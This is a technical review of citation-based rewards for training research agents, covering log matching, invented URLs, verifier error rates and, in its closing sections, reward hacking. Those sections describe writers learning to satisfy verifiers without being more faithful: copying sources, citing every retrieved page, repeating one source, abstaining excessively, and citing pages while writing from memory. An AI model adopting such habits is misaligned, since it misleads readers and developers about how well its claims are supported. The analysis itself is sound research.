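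If the splitter drops the conclusion, the sentence gets a full score even if the inference is weak. If the splitter keeps it and the verifier checks each page separately, the conclusion fails for the same reason as the revenue growth in the earlier example. Neither case tests whether the four facts justify the conclusion. Hu and colleagues list missing causal, comparative and contrasting links among the splitting errors that turned correct verdicts into wrong ones. *DeepFact*'s catalogue of errors, which draws on real model failures, includes reversing cause and effect and merging separate facts into a misleading claim. If a causal claim were split into one atomic claim for each event, that it happened, both would pass regardless of which event caused the other.

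Comparisons are easier to handle than causal claims. The legal reward's second pass can credit them, but the figures must still include their dates and definitions, or the judge may approve a comparison between one town's growth over five years and another's over one. Software can also do the arithmetic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes VeriFin, which uses a logic solver to check financial claims against filed data. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

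The survey found no general criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth. Even when a split preserves truth, it can lose what the original wording suggested. If a report says that a finance director resigned and that auditors then found money missing, readers may infer a connection that neither fact supports.

One remedy is to check the whole sentence as well as its parts, and to give the judge every page cited for it so that the judge can consider the evidence from both towns together. But that evidence only makes the conclusion about fares more likely, so the judge would have to decide how much evidence is enough for "probably", which takes more than reading comprehension.

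## Citations to pages the agent never retrieved

A citation reward relies mostly on a model's judgement to pick out the claims and decide whether a page supports them. But no model is needed to check whether the agent retrieved a cited page, because a program can look up the citation's address or ID in the tool log. This check takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, though the developer has to decide what counts as a match.

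### Matching citations to the log

Matching citations to the log is easiest when the software issues its own IDs, as DR Tulu's does. Terzolo and colleagues hash a web page's address into a fixed string of characters and use that string as the page's ID. A model is very unlikely to have memorised that string in training, so a cited ID that appears in the log almost certainly came from a tool.

Ordinary web addresses take more work to compare, because one document can have several. Suppose the agent opens the Wikipedia article on the Thousand Islands Parkway through a link that ends in a tracking code, then cites the plain address. An exact comparison would wrongly conclude that the agent never retrieved the article. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of how websites get AI search engines to cite them, lists other causes of this problem, including redirects, links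 to a section of a page, mobile versions and translations.

*AI Answer Engine Citation Behavior An Empirical Analysis of the GEO16 Framework* (2025) describes a typical way to clean up web addresses: a program puts the site name in lower case, removes tracking codes and section links, follows redirects, applies the page's preferred address and merges duplicates. Singha Roy and colleagues also treat a preprint's abstract page and its PDF as one source. For papers with several versions, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTRICITE*, compare scholarly identifiers first and fall back on the title.

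With loose matching, a citation to a paper's PDF will pass even if the agent opened only the abstract page and the claim concerns a detail on page nine.

The developer also has to decide what counts as retrieving a page:

- **Failed fetches.** A request can return an error or a login screen. Singha Roy and colleagues count only successful fetches. A failure doesn't prove that the page is missing, since many sites block automated visitors, but it does mean that the agent hasn't read the page.
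- **Search snippets.** DR Tulu's reward accepts them, which is consistent, because its judge also reads only the snippet. If the judge reads the full page instead, the writer can get credit for text it never saw.
- **Links inside pages.** The Wikipedia article's footnotes contain addresses that the agent may never open. The program should therefore search the list of results and fetched pages, not all the text in the log.

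During long rollouts, the software may remove or shorten old text to make room in the model's context. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) counts a paper as seen if it appeared in any search result, even if that text later left the context, and records separately whether the agent looked inside the paper. A reward based on the log can check whether a page was once available to the writer, but not whether the writer still had its text when it wrote the sentence citing it.

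Summaries can introduce references that aren't in the source. The paragraph-based legal reward described earlier comes from *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on models for legal and other professional work. In one of the report's examples, a model summarised an English court's guidance on lay helpers and said that the guidance referred to a case from 1970. The guidance doesn't list that case. If a program searched the summary instead of the original document, the case would appear to have come from the source.

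### Invented, recalled and misapplied sources

Three failures that a reader might simply call bad citations give different patterns of results:

| Citation | Does the page exist? | Is it in the log? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented address | No | No | No |
| Real page recalled from training but never opened | Yes, unless its owner has removed it | No | Possibly |
| Opened page cited for the wrong claim | Yes | Yes | No |

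Requesting a URL doesn't reliably show whether a model invented it or recalled it. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes a model that recalled the URL of an official government source whose site had since shut down, so the link was dead, as an invented one would be.

Chen, Parker and colleagues found that every model they ran sometimes answered a research question without calling a tool, even though it had retrieval tools and no evidence yet. Some models did this about a hundred times as often as others. Such an answer typically cited seven addresses. The researchers call all of these addresses invented because the model had fetched nothing, but some may have been real pages that it never retrieved. To correct this behavior, they trained their model on pairs of responses to the same situation, in which the preferred response searched first.

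### How often models invent addresses

Rao and colleagues requested every address that ten systems cited in answers to 100 research questions. They looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive had a copy, they classed the link as stale, and if not, as hallucinated. These are five of the ten systems:

| System | Addresses | Dead | Hallucinated | Stale |
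|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |

Overall, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. But almost three-quarters of the agents' addresses came from Gemini's agent, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models. These figures therefore don't show that deep research in general leads models to invent more addresses.

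The method is approximate. It counts a real page as hallucinated if the page has gone offline and the archive never saved it. The researchers left out pages that refused access, and when they tested a sample of these in a real browser, nearly all were live. The systems are also old, and the newer models in the literature test mentioned at the start invented no citations.

None of these figures measures how many cited pages the agents had retrieved, because a live page recalled from memory counts as a success. The low opening rates that Singha Roy and colleagues found for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are a closer measure, but an agent may have seen a snippet of a page it didn't open. The researchers couldn't measure the rate for Gemini Deep Research, which returns the report and its links without the steps behind them. Outside evaluators can test whether the links from such a system work,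 but only the developer can compare them with the retrieval log.

Models can also fix dead links without further training. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests addresses and let them revise their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged. The tool checks only that a page exists, so a model can pass the check without reading the page.

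### Penalties, gates and existence rewards

In DR Tulu's reward, the share of distinct cited IDs that are in the snippet store makes up 40% of the citation score. An invented ID counts once no matter how many claims cite it, and a report with no citations gets zero for this part. *Dr.Credit* (2026) gives the same 40% weight to references that match evidence from the rollout, but its whole citation reward is only 15% of the total reward.

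Chen, Parker and colleagues compare citations with databases instead of the log. Their validity score is the share of cited authorities, such as court cases, that the program can find in a database, so a real case passes even if the model recalled it and never opened it. Their alignment score checks whether a written citation and the link beside it lead to the same document. This catches a sentence that names one case and links to another. A log check would miss that error if the agent had opened the linked page. They used both scores only for the smaller of their two models.

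*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trains agents to write and answer peer reviews. An agent gets +1 if its in-text citations exactly match its reference list and −1 if they don't, before other adjustments. Citing an invented paper would not lower this part of the reward if the paper appeared in both places.

The strictest check is a hard gate, which rejects the whole report. *MIRA* (Wu, Tuo and colleagues, 2026) uses one for an agent that writes illustrated reports. Every citation must match a page that the agent opened and that returned usable text. Search snippets don't count. If a draft fails, the gate lists the faults and the agent can revise and resubmit, but a third rejection ends the run. Wu and colleagues use the gate when the agent writes reports and to select fine-tuning examples, but not as a reinforcement learning reward.

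In a test on 32 questions, reports cited an average of 5.3 opened pages without the gate and 8.7 with it. Part of this rise probably comes from a separate rule that each report must cite at least eight sources. Model calls per question rose from 43.5 to 63.6. Of the 32 reports, 25 passed every check, including those on length and images.

In one of their examples, a draft on Roman concrete failed because three of its references were unreachable. The agent found three replacements and added them to its references, but it didn't revise the sentences or renumber the citations. One claim now pointed to the wrong page and another cited a page that didn't mention it, but the gate can't detect such errors and accepted the draft.

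Using a gate as the reward would also magnify matching errors. If the program wrongly rejects 1% of sound citations, and these errors are independent, a report with fifty sound citations would fail about 39% of the time. With a proportional score, the same errors would lower the report's reward only slightly.

Software can also prevent invented citations by letting the agent choose only from retrieved sources. Choi and colleagues do this in a task where the agent reads a passage with its citation removed and must find the missing paper. Every paper it selects is real, but it found the originally cited paper only 49.4% of the time before training and 59.8% after.

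### The cost of one invented ID

In the five-claim report used earlier to explain DR Tulu's reward, one claim cites an ID that the model made up, and the citation reward is 0.62. The writer could change that claim in several ways:

| Change | Mean F1 | Cited IDs that resolve | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 3 of 4 | 0.62 |
| Drop the citation but keep the claim | 0.533 | 3 of 3 | 0.72 |
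| Cite a retrieved but irrelevant snippet | 0.533 | 4 of 4 | 0.72 |
| Delete the claim and its citation | 0.667 | 3 of 3 | 0.80 |
| Cite a retrieved snippet that fully supports the claim | 0.733 | 4 of 4 | 0.84 |

Every alternative scores higher than citing an invented ID, so the reward discourages invention. But deleting the claim earns 0.18 of the possible 0.22 gain without any further search, so the citation reward alone strongly encourages the writer to leave the claim out and does little to encourage finding a source.

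The rest of the reward can reverse this. Terzolo and colleagues give the rubric a weight of 0.7 and citations 0.1. Deleting the claim would add 0.018 to the total, but if the claim satisfied one of ten equally weighted criteria, deleting it would also subtract 0.07, so the writer would score higher by keeping it. Dropping only the invented ID would add 0.01, but the total could easily lose more than that through the rubric if the judge gave higher marks to reports that looked well sourced.

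The penalty shrinks further in a long report. With fifty distinct citations, one invented ID lowers the citation reward by 0.4 ÷ 50 = 0.008 and the total reward by 0.0008. Differences in the rubric score will usually outweigh this unless the rollouts are otherwise equal. The penalty is more likely to stop a habit of inventing sources than to prevent a single invention in a good report.

As Chen, Parker and colleagues trained their smaller model, uncited claims fell from about 13% of all claims to 1%. They attribute this to the writer adding citations, an explanation that fits the large gap between the weights for supported and uncited claims. But leaving out uncited claims would also lower the share, so the drop is only some evidence that the writer learned to cite more.

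Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, tested a reward for existence alone. An 8-billion-parameter model answered medical questions from memory, and a program looked up its references in two scholarly indexes. The reward was:

reward = (real references − 2 × invented references) ÷ all references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

An answer with no references scored −1, a penalty meant to discourage leaving them out. But the average answer scored −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best, so citing nothing would have scored above average throughout. The model still gave seven or eight references. GRPO can reinforce only behavior that appears in the sampled answers, and answers without references were probably too rare for the model to learn from them. A model that sometimes left out its references might have learned to stop citing.

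### Correct references from memory

The main objection to penalising every unretrieved citation is that a recalled reference can be correct and useful. A doctor who asks about irritable bowel syndrome may benefit from a real review article even if the model never opened it. Goyal argues that models already remember many real references, and that searching takes time and can bring in unreliable pages. Training reduced the share of invented references from 85.5% to 76.7%, which is still far too high to be useful. The objection is stronger for current models, which invent far fewer references.

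A writer that hasn't read a page during the task may remember its title and general subject but not its finding, and the page may have changed since training. For example, when asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, Goyal's trained model moved towards well-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia, which didn't address the question.

The agent can usually open the page it remembers. The citation will then be in the log, and the verifier can compare the claim with the text. This doesn't work for a printed book or an article behind a paywall. A report could list such works as further reading, marked as unread, and the reward could leave them out of the citation score as long as no claim relied on them.

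## How often the verifier is wrong

Once a citation matches a page in the log, the reward depends on the verifier's verdict. A false positive gives the writer credit for an unsupported claim, and a false negative withholds credit for a supported one.

### How a verifier reaches a verdict

An entailment model scores how strongly a passage supports a claim. Most web pages are too long for one comparison, so a program cuts each page into chunks, scores the claim against each chunk and keeps the highest score. The claim passes if that score is above a threshold, which *MiniCheck* sets at 0.5.

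Scoring a claim against each chunk of a page and keeping the highest score works if one chunk contains all the evidence. If a page gives a company's founding year at the top and the money it has raised at the bottom, neither chunk supports a claim that mentions both, so the claim fails. Keeping the highest score also makes false positives more likely on long pages. If the model wrongly accepts 1% of chunks and these errors are independent, an unsupported claim has a 26% chance of passing on a page with 30 chunks.

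An LLM judge can read the claim with all or much of the page. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) prompts its judge to use only the supplied evidence and to say whether that evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The judge must also take into account numbers, units, experimental conditions and qualifiers such as "approximately".

Judges don't always follow the rule against outside knowledge. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers on claims based on common misconceptions. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.6 out of 100, and their much smaller model scored 82.7. They think GPT-4o-mini relied on its own knowledge when a claim sounded right, while their model had to cite the source at every step.

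### Typical mistakes

A number in a claim can match a number in the source that describes something else. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could tell which claims in papers by AI research agents were traceable to a source. The model accepted 97% of the traceable claims, but 11 of the 102 claims it accepted weren't traceable. A simple matching program accepted only about half of the traceable claims. Only one of the 52 claims accepted by both the program and the model wasn't traceable, compared with one in five of those accepted by the model alone.

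A verifier that is strict about wording will reject some fair paraphrases along with unsupported claims. The model that Yuan and colleagues trained correctly rejected a claim that subjects "significantly improved", because the source said that 60% of them improved and didn't support the word "significantly". But it also rejected a claim that a policy aimed to reduce emissions, because the source spoke of lowering greenhouse gas output.

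**Negation and contradiction.** To refute a claim, a verifier has to find the passage that conflicts with it and detect the conflict, which may depend on one "not" or a date. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested models on finding the evidence and then judging the claim. On one dataset, GPT-4o got both steps right for 33% of supported claims but only 4% of refuted ones.

Checking a claim can require inference across passages. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a summary says that some airlines blame weather and labour problems, but that experts disagree. In the source, the expert accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labour excuse. To see that the summary is wrong, the verifier has to combine the expert's reply with what another speaker said earlier.

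If a chunk contains a table's figures but not its column headings, the verifier can't match a revenue figure to its year. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck did much worse than the best large model on two datasets, one that requires reasoning over complex formats such as tables and one that requires combining several facts.

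Training a verifier to catch the errors it misses can make it worse at catching others. Yuan and colleagues trained a larger version of their model on examples of the types of errors it missed most. Its score rose by 15 points on a test of machine-written errors but fell by 12 on the misconceptions. Before this training, it rejected a claim that carrots "significantly" improve healthy adults' night vision, which contradicted the source. After one of the later rounds of training, it accepted the claim.

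### Accuracy against human labels

In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 judged about 85% of citations correctly. The test answers came from Microsoft's New Bing, which also ran on GPT-4, so the writer and the judge may have shared blind spots. *AttributionBench* (2024) found the task still very hard for GPT-4 and a fine-tuned GPT-3.5.

*MiniCheck* combined ten human-labelled datasets into a test called LLM-AggreFact. An entailment model with 770 million parameters matched GPT-4 on this test at a small fraction of the cost. Much of the model's training data was documents in which each fact followed only from two sentences together. Removing either sentence made a supported claim unsupported, which trained the model to check for both.

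The human labels used to test verifiers can also be wrong. Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 examples from 14 datasets and ran four LLM verifiers on them. They then inspected 344 cases in which a verifier disagreed with the human label and gave reasons that three LLM judges approved. The human label was wrong in 117 of these cases, the example was ambiguous in 159, and the verifier was wrong in 68.

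They corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples to create a test called ClearFacts. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

| Verifier | Before cleaning | ClearFacts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 |

Cleaning raised every score and moved MiniCheck from second place to fifth among the nine verifiers. However, people checked only the labels that at least one of four models disagreed with. A wrong label that all four models agreed with would have stayed in the test, so the cleaned scores may be somewhat too high for LLMs.

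Many of the ambiguous cases depend on what the verifier may assume. In one, the source and the claim call the same football club by different names, "Red Devils" and "United". A judge that knows both names accepts the claim, but a person who doesn't may reject it. Rounding causes similar disputes, such as whether 1,000.3 supports 1,000. A developer can settle some of these cases by putting worked examples in the prompt. Nine such examples improved 11 of the 12 LLMs that Seo and colleagues tested.

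The 3-billion-parameter verifier in *SEVA* scored 69.0 on ClearFacts, close to GPT-4o-mini's 69.8 but far below MiniCheck. The SEVA verifier accepted 25.4% of unsupported claims and rejected 35.9% of supported ones. Unlike MiniCheck, it explains its verdicts by quoting the matching passages, reasoning step by step and naming the type of error. Yuan and colleagues report near-perfect scores for these quotations and steps. The scoring rules mostly check that each field contains text of a suitable length and a valid label, so high scores don't show that the explanations are right.

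A verifier that searches for its own evidence can fail in more ways. He and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO to search up to three times, label the claim and list its evidence. For claims with a definite answer, the model got full credit for the label only if it had found all the evidence annotators had marked. This was meant to stop it from accepting a claim after checking only one part. Across five datasets, training raised the share of correct labels from 43–63% to 61–70%, but the label and evidence were both right for only 29–54% of claims. The larger untrained models were less likely to answer that the evidence was insufficient, and one often labeled claims as refuted when evidence was missing.

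Other studies measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. In *FACTUM* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B agreed with human assessors almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.68 against 0.71). The gap was much larger in *Beyond fabrication*, where Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.64 on whether a claim was traceable and two annotators reached 0.96. The tasks differ, so the newer model's lower figure doesn't mean that judges have become worse, but a strong recent model can still fall well short of human annotators.

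Overall agreement can also hide a much higher error rate for one verdict than for the other. Two annotators in the study by Amatya and colleagues labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. If a reward had penalised every "unsupported" label, about a third of the penalties on these claims would have been undeserved. When the evidence came from Wikipedia instead, the annotators confirmed 76% of the "supported" labels and 78% of the "unsupported" ones, so how errors divide between the two labels depends on the evidence as well as the verifier.

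### Experts and the 60.8% result

Most of these figures assume that the human label is right. *DeepFact* tested that assumption on research reports. Each specialist in the study proposed six questions in fields where they had published as first author, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about checking.

A quarter of the claims the specialists labelled were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made the unsupported ones by planting errors in real sentences, such as a wrong citation or a missing qualifier. For the supported ones, they chose narrow claims whose citations an LLM and a person had both checked. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that full pay depended on passing them.

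The specialists got 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims right. Planted errors made up 120 of those claims, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, assuming that any kind of rejection counted as correct for a planted error. On the same assumption, the specialists must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors, more than a quarter, even if they wrongly rejected every supported claim.

The researchers then asked the specialists to audit existing verdicts. A verifier agent checked the same claims and had to give evidence wherever it disagreed with the current label. The specialist compared the two arguments and changed the label only if the agent's was stronger. Three audits followed the unassisted round, each with a stronger agent, and accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%. In the first audit, the specialists corrected their own mistakes on 22.4% of the hidden claims after seeing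 a correct verdict, and switched from a right answer to an agent's wrong one on only 2.8%.

The verifier that came out of this work, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for documents and summarises them, then asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. With GPT-4.1, it labelled 83.4% of the test claims correctly. SAFE, which judges claims from search snippets, scored 55.9% with the same model. The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval, because two of the three audits used versions of it to challenge the labels. The hidden claims avoid this problem because the researchers fixed their answers in advance, and no other verifier beat DeepFact-Eval on them.

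These results weaken the case for treating agreement with human labels as proof of a verifier's accuracy. On hard claims, a verifier better than the annotators would be marked wrong whenever it correctly disagreed with them. When the researchers audited DeepFact-Eval's disagreements with the labels in SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, the verifier's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7%. But they audited only disagreements, which could only raise the estimate. A fair audit would also sample cases where the verifier and the label agree.

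The 60.8% doesn't apply directly to a reward based on the tool log, because the specialists had to judge claims against the scientific literature, which can take hours per claim. Comparing a claim with one page is much easier, and the annotators in *Beyond fabrication* nearly always agreed. But two people can overlook the same error, so it would help to include planted errors in any test of a verifier.

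### What the errors do to a score

Let a be the false positive rate, b the false negative rate and s the share of a report's claims that its sources really support. Supported claims pass with probability 1 − b and unsupported ones with probability a, so the average score is:

s × (1 − b) + (1 − s) × a = a + (1 − a − b) × s

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a report with 60% of its claims supported scores 0.62 on average, and one with 90% scores 0.83. The verifier's errors shrink the true difference of 0.30 to 0.21 by multiplying it by 1 − a − b, which is 0.7 here. If this factor is 0, the average score doesn't depend on support, and if it is negative, reports with a smaller share of supported claims score higher on average.

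Individual scores also vary around these averages. Suppose each report has 40 claims and the verifier's errors are independent. The variance of a report's score is:

[s × b × (1 − b) + (1 − s) × a × (1 − a)] ÷ 40

This gives 0.0030 for the first report and 0.0024 for the second. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of these two numbers, about 0.07. A gap of 0.21 is three times as large, so the verifier would almost never score the worse report higher. But if the true shares were 80% and 90%, the average gap would be only 0.07, and the worse report would score higher about one time in six.

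A verifier's accuracy doesn't tell a developer how large 1 − a − b is. The precision and recall that *DeepFact* reports imply these approximate error rates:

| Verifier | Accuracy | a | b | 1 − a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| GPT-Researcher, adapted as a verifier | 69.1% | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

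GPT-Researcher is 13 points more accurate than SAFE but preserves no more of the difference between reports. It accepts nearly every claim, which helps its accuracy because about 61% of the test claims were supported. The *SEVA* model's error rates on ClearFacts imply that it preserves 39% of the difference.

### Random and systematic errors

GRPO compares reports within a group and rescales their rewards, so the constant a drops out. A small factor makes noise a larger part of each update, but doesn't by itself make the updates smaller. Random errors favour a different report each time, so they largely cancel out over thousands of groups.

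Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning in *Checking the Checkers*. They call an error random if it depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other property, such as format or wording. They conclude that random errors mostly slow learning. In one of these studies, Lv, Xie and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and a model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors.

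A Llama model in the same experiments, however, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong. Random errors can also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed or a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. False positives seem to do more harm than false negatives. When Rad, Filom and colleagues trained a model to write code with a factor of 0.3, it scored 14.6 if most errors were false positives and 16.0 if most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

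Systematic errors don't cancel out. Suppose a verifier often rejects carefully qualified sentences. One report qualifies its claims, and 90% of them are supported. Another uses flat statements, and 80% are supported. If the verifier accepts 20% of unsupported claims in both reports, but rejects 25% of supported claims in the first and 5% in the second, the average scores are 0.70 and 0.80. The less faithful report scores higher in most comparisons, and more training strengthens the preference for flat statements. The damage can be much worse if a writer learns to make the verifier accept unsupported claims.

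Errors can also be correlated without favouring one style. If a program garbles a table, the verifier may misjudge every claim that relies on that table. With a correlation of 0.1 between the errors in a report, the noise in the earlier example would rise from 0.07 to 0.16. The verifier would then rank the 60% report above the 90% report about one time in ten.

Adding more judges may not help much. In a study by Kohli that Gupta and Joshi review, nine frontier judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes.

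A developer can't rely on error rates measured before training. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers a verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger. That verifier had no reference answers and was tested outside reinforcement learning, so the drop may be a different size when training a report writer. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the writer's own output at the start and end of training. Most of the training studies they review use mathematics or code, where one verdict covers the whole answer. A report's score averages many verdicts, which should reduce random noise but not a bias the verdicts share.

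### A signal-to-noise test for judges

An LLM judge may give the same report different scores on different occasions. Chen, Parker and colleagues, who developed the legal reward in *Thomson*, measure this before using a judge in training:

1. They collect several responses to each of a fixed set of prompts.
2. The judge scores every response several times under the same settings.
3. They calculate the variance among repeated scores for the same response and average it over all responses. This is the judge's noise.
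4. They draw one score at random for each response and calculate the variance among responses to the same prompt. They use one score because the judge scores each response only once in training.

The variance in the last step contains both real differences and noise, so they subtract the noise:

signal-to-noise ratio² = (variance among responses ÷ variance among repeated scores) − 1

If the variance among responses is 0.010 and the variance among repeated scores is 0.004, the squared ratio is 1.5 and the ratio is about 1.2. A judge that scored at random would have a ratio of about 0, because all the variation among responses would be noise.

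The researchers found that the ratio helped predict whether a reward would improve during training. They use it to compare judge models, prompts, reasoning levels and numbers of criteria per call, and they reject settings in which noise dominates. They also allow for noise when choosing pairs of better and worse responses for an earlier training stage, dropping any pair whose factuality scores differ by less than 0.10.

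The ratio measures whether a judge is consistent, not whether it is right. A judge that always gives longer reports higher marks would have an excellent ratio. If the verifier in the 40-claim example gave the same wrong verdicts every time, its measured noise would be zero, and the errors behind the 0.07 would count as signal. Chen, Parker and colleagues therefore still compare the judge's scores with expert preferences. Experts can't repeat that work after every change to a prompt, so the ratio serves as a quick first screen.

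## How writers learn to satisfy the verifier without being more faithful

Training favours any change to a writer's reports that raises the score, even one that only gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake. Researchers call this reward hacking. It requires no knowledge of the verifier and no intention to deceive.

Suppose a verifier accepts unsupported claims more often when several links follow them, and 5% of rollouts contain such clusters. A group of eight rollouts has a 34% chance of including at least one such rollout. That rollout tends to score above its group's average, so GRPO makes clusters more likely. Once 20% of rollouts contain them, 83% of groups include at least one, and the habit spreads faster, which wouldn't happen if the verifier's errors were random.

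Agents in training also tend to learn easy ways to earn reward before difficult ones. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a small fixed reward for declining to answer. When declining earned 0.05, an agent that had not first been fine-tuned on examples of searching ended up declining 99.9% of questions. The same kind of agent got 49% of answers right when declining earned nothing, so by declining it earned about a tenth of the reward it could have earned by answering. An agent that had been fine-tuned first declined only 24% of questions, even when declining earned 0.2.

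Adding a link is also easier than choosing a good source. In the reports of Chen, Parker and colleagues, uncited claims almost disappeared by the middle of training, but the share of claims with irrelevant citations fell only from about 19% to 14%.

### Copying the source

A verifier that is strict about wording gives the writer more reason to copy, because sentences copied from the source almost always pass and fair paraphrases sometimes fail.

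Copied sentences are usually faithful, but they can lose their context. Suppose a page lists the arguments of people who opposed the transfer of a parkway. A writer that copies one argument without the list's introduction presents an opponent's view as fact, and a verifier that looks for matching words will accept it. A report made of extracts may also fail to compare its sources or answer the question.

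DR Tulu's evolving rubrics can include a criterion that penalizes copying, but the paper doesn't report how often its writer copied or whether such a criterion reduced copying. A similar criterion worked against stray Python code, which is visible in the report itself. Copying is harder to spot because the judge that applies the criteria doesn't receive the sources and would have to guess from the style. If every report in a group contained copied text, the system would also delete the criterion, because it would no longer distinguish between the reports.

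A program could detect copying more reliably by looking for long runs of words that appear in both the report and the tool log. It would need to exempt marked quotations, which help the reader.

### Citing every page

Several rewards give credit for more citations than a claim needs. DR Tulu's reward rarely penalises a surplus citation, and the citation may even add support. Adding real citations also lowers the share that are invented. If three of a report's four cited IDs are real, adding six more real ones raises the share of real IDs from 0.75 to 0.90 and the citation reward by 0.06.

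Zhu and colleagues reward the number of sources directly. Their score for citation format is:

format score = Q × (0.7 + 0.1 × spread + 0.2 × count)

Q is the share of cited IDs that are real, multiplied by the share of cited claims that aren't trivially short. Spread measures how evenly the citations run through the report, and count is the number of different valid sources divided by six, capped at 1. If Q is 1, going from three sources to six adds 0.1 to this score and 0.008 to the total reward. Repairing one unsupported claim in a fifty-claim report adds 0.0024, less than a third as much. Citing more than six sources carries no penalty.

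Zhang, Fan and colleagues call the practice of citing every retrieved document "citation hacking". They designed a penalty to prevent it but don't report how often it happened. Their agent gives a short answer and a list of document IDs. An LLM judge compares the documents with a reference list of the facts needed for the answer and produces two scores. Coverage is the share of those facts that the documents contain. Redundancy is 0 if every document is useful, 0.25 if fewer than a quarter are repetitive or irrelevant, 0.5 for a quarter to a half, and 1 for more. The advantage is then:

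advantage = 2 × answer + 3 × coverage − 1 × redundancy

Before adding the three terms, the program rescales each one within the group to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a question needs four documents, and four rollouts all give the right answer, so that the answer term is 0:

| Rollout | Coverage | Redundancy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the four documents needed | 1 | 0 | +3.58 |
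| Cites everything it retrieved | 1 | 1 | +1.27 |
| Cites two of the four | 0.5 | 0 | −2.42 |
| Cites the other two | 0.5 | 0 | −2.42 |

Precise citation scores best, but citing everything still has a positive advantage, so training reinforces it too. Training would stop reinforcing it only as precise rollouts became common. If every rollout cited everything, they would all have the same redundancy score, and the penalty would have no effect after rescaling.

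The experiments don't isolate the penalty, so its effect is unknown. The method also needs a list of required facts, which open-ended reports don't have. A precision term for each citation, like the one Huang and colleagues used, doesn't need such a list.

### Repeating one easy source

If a reward counts the share of citations that are real, a writer can raise its score by citing one well-known source again and again. Chen, Parker and colleagues added a diversity score to discourage this:

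diversity = number of different sources ÷ sum of the square roots of their citation counts

A source cited twice contributes √2 to the denominator, so a report that cites only that source, twice, scores 1 ÷ 1.41, or 0.71. Dividing the number of sources by the number of citations would give 0.5. The square root makes the penalty for occasional reuse milder, as these examples with ten citations show:

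| Pattern of citations | Diversity | Sources ÷ citations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten sources, once each | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| One source six times, four others once each | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| Two sources, five times each | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| One source ten times | 0.32 | 0.1 |

The score doesn't depend on whether the repetition is justified, though a report about one statute may need to cite it throughout. The score also rewards adding marginal sources. In the second pattern, citing one more source once raises diversity from 0.78 to 0.81. A writer trained on diversity alone would therefore learn to cite more pages, the habit the redundancy penalty is meant to prevent. Chen, Parker and colleagues used the diversity score only for their smaller model and give no figures for repeated citation with and without it.

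### Citing pages that played no part

Suppose an agent remembers from its training data that the parkway changed hands in 1970. It searches anyway, ignores the results, writes the date from memory and cites the Wikipedia article it retrieved. The citation passes because the page is in the log and supports the claim, and a reader who follows the link will find the date. But an agent with this habit may also write from memory when the page contradicts the claim, which leaves the verifier to detect the mismatch.

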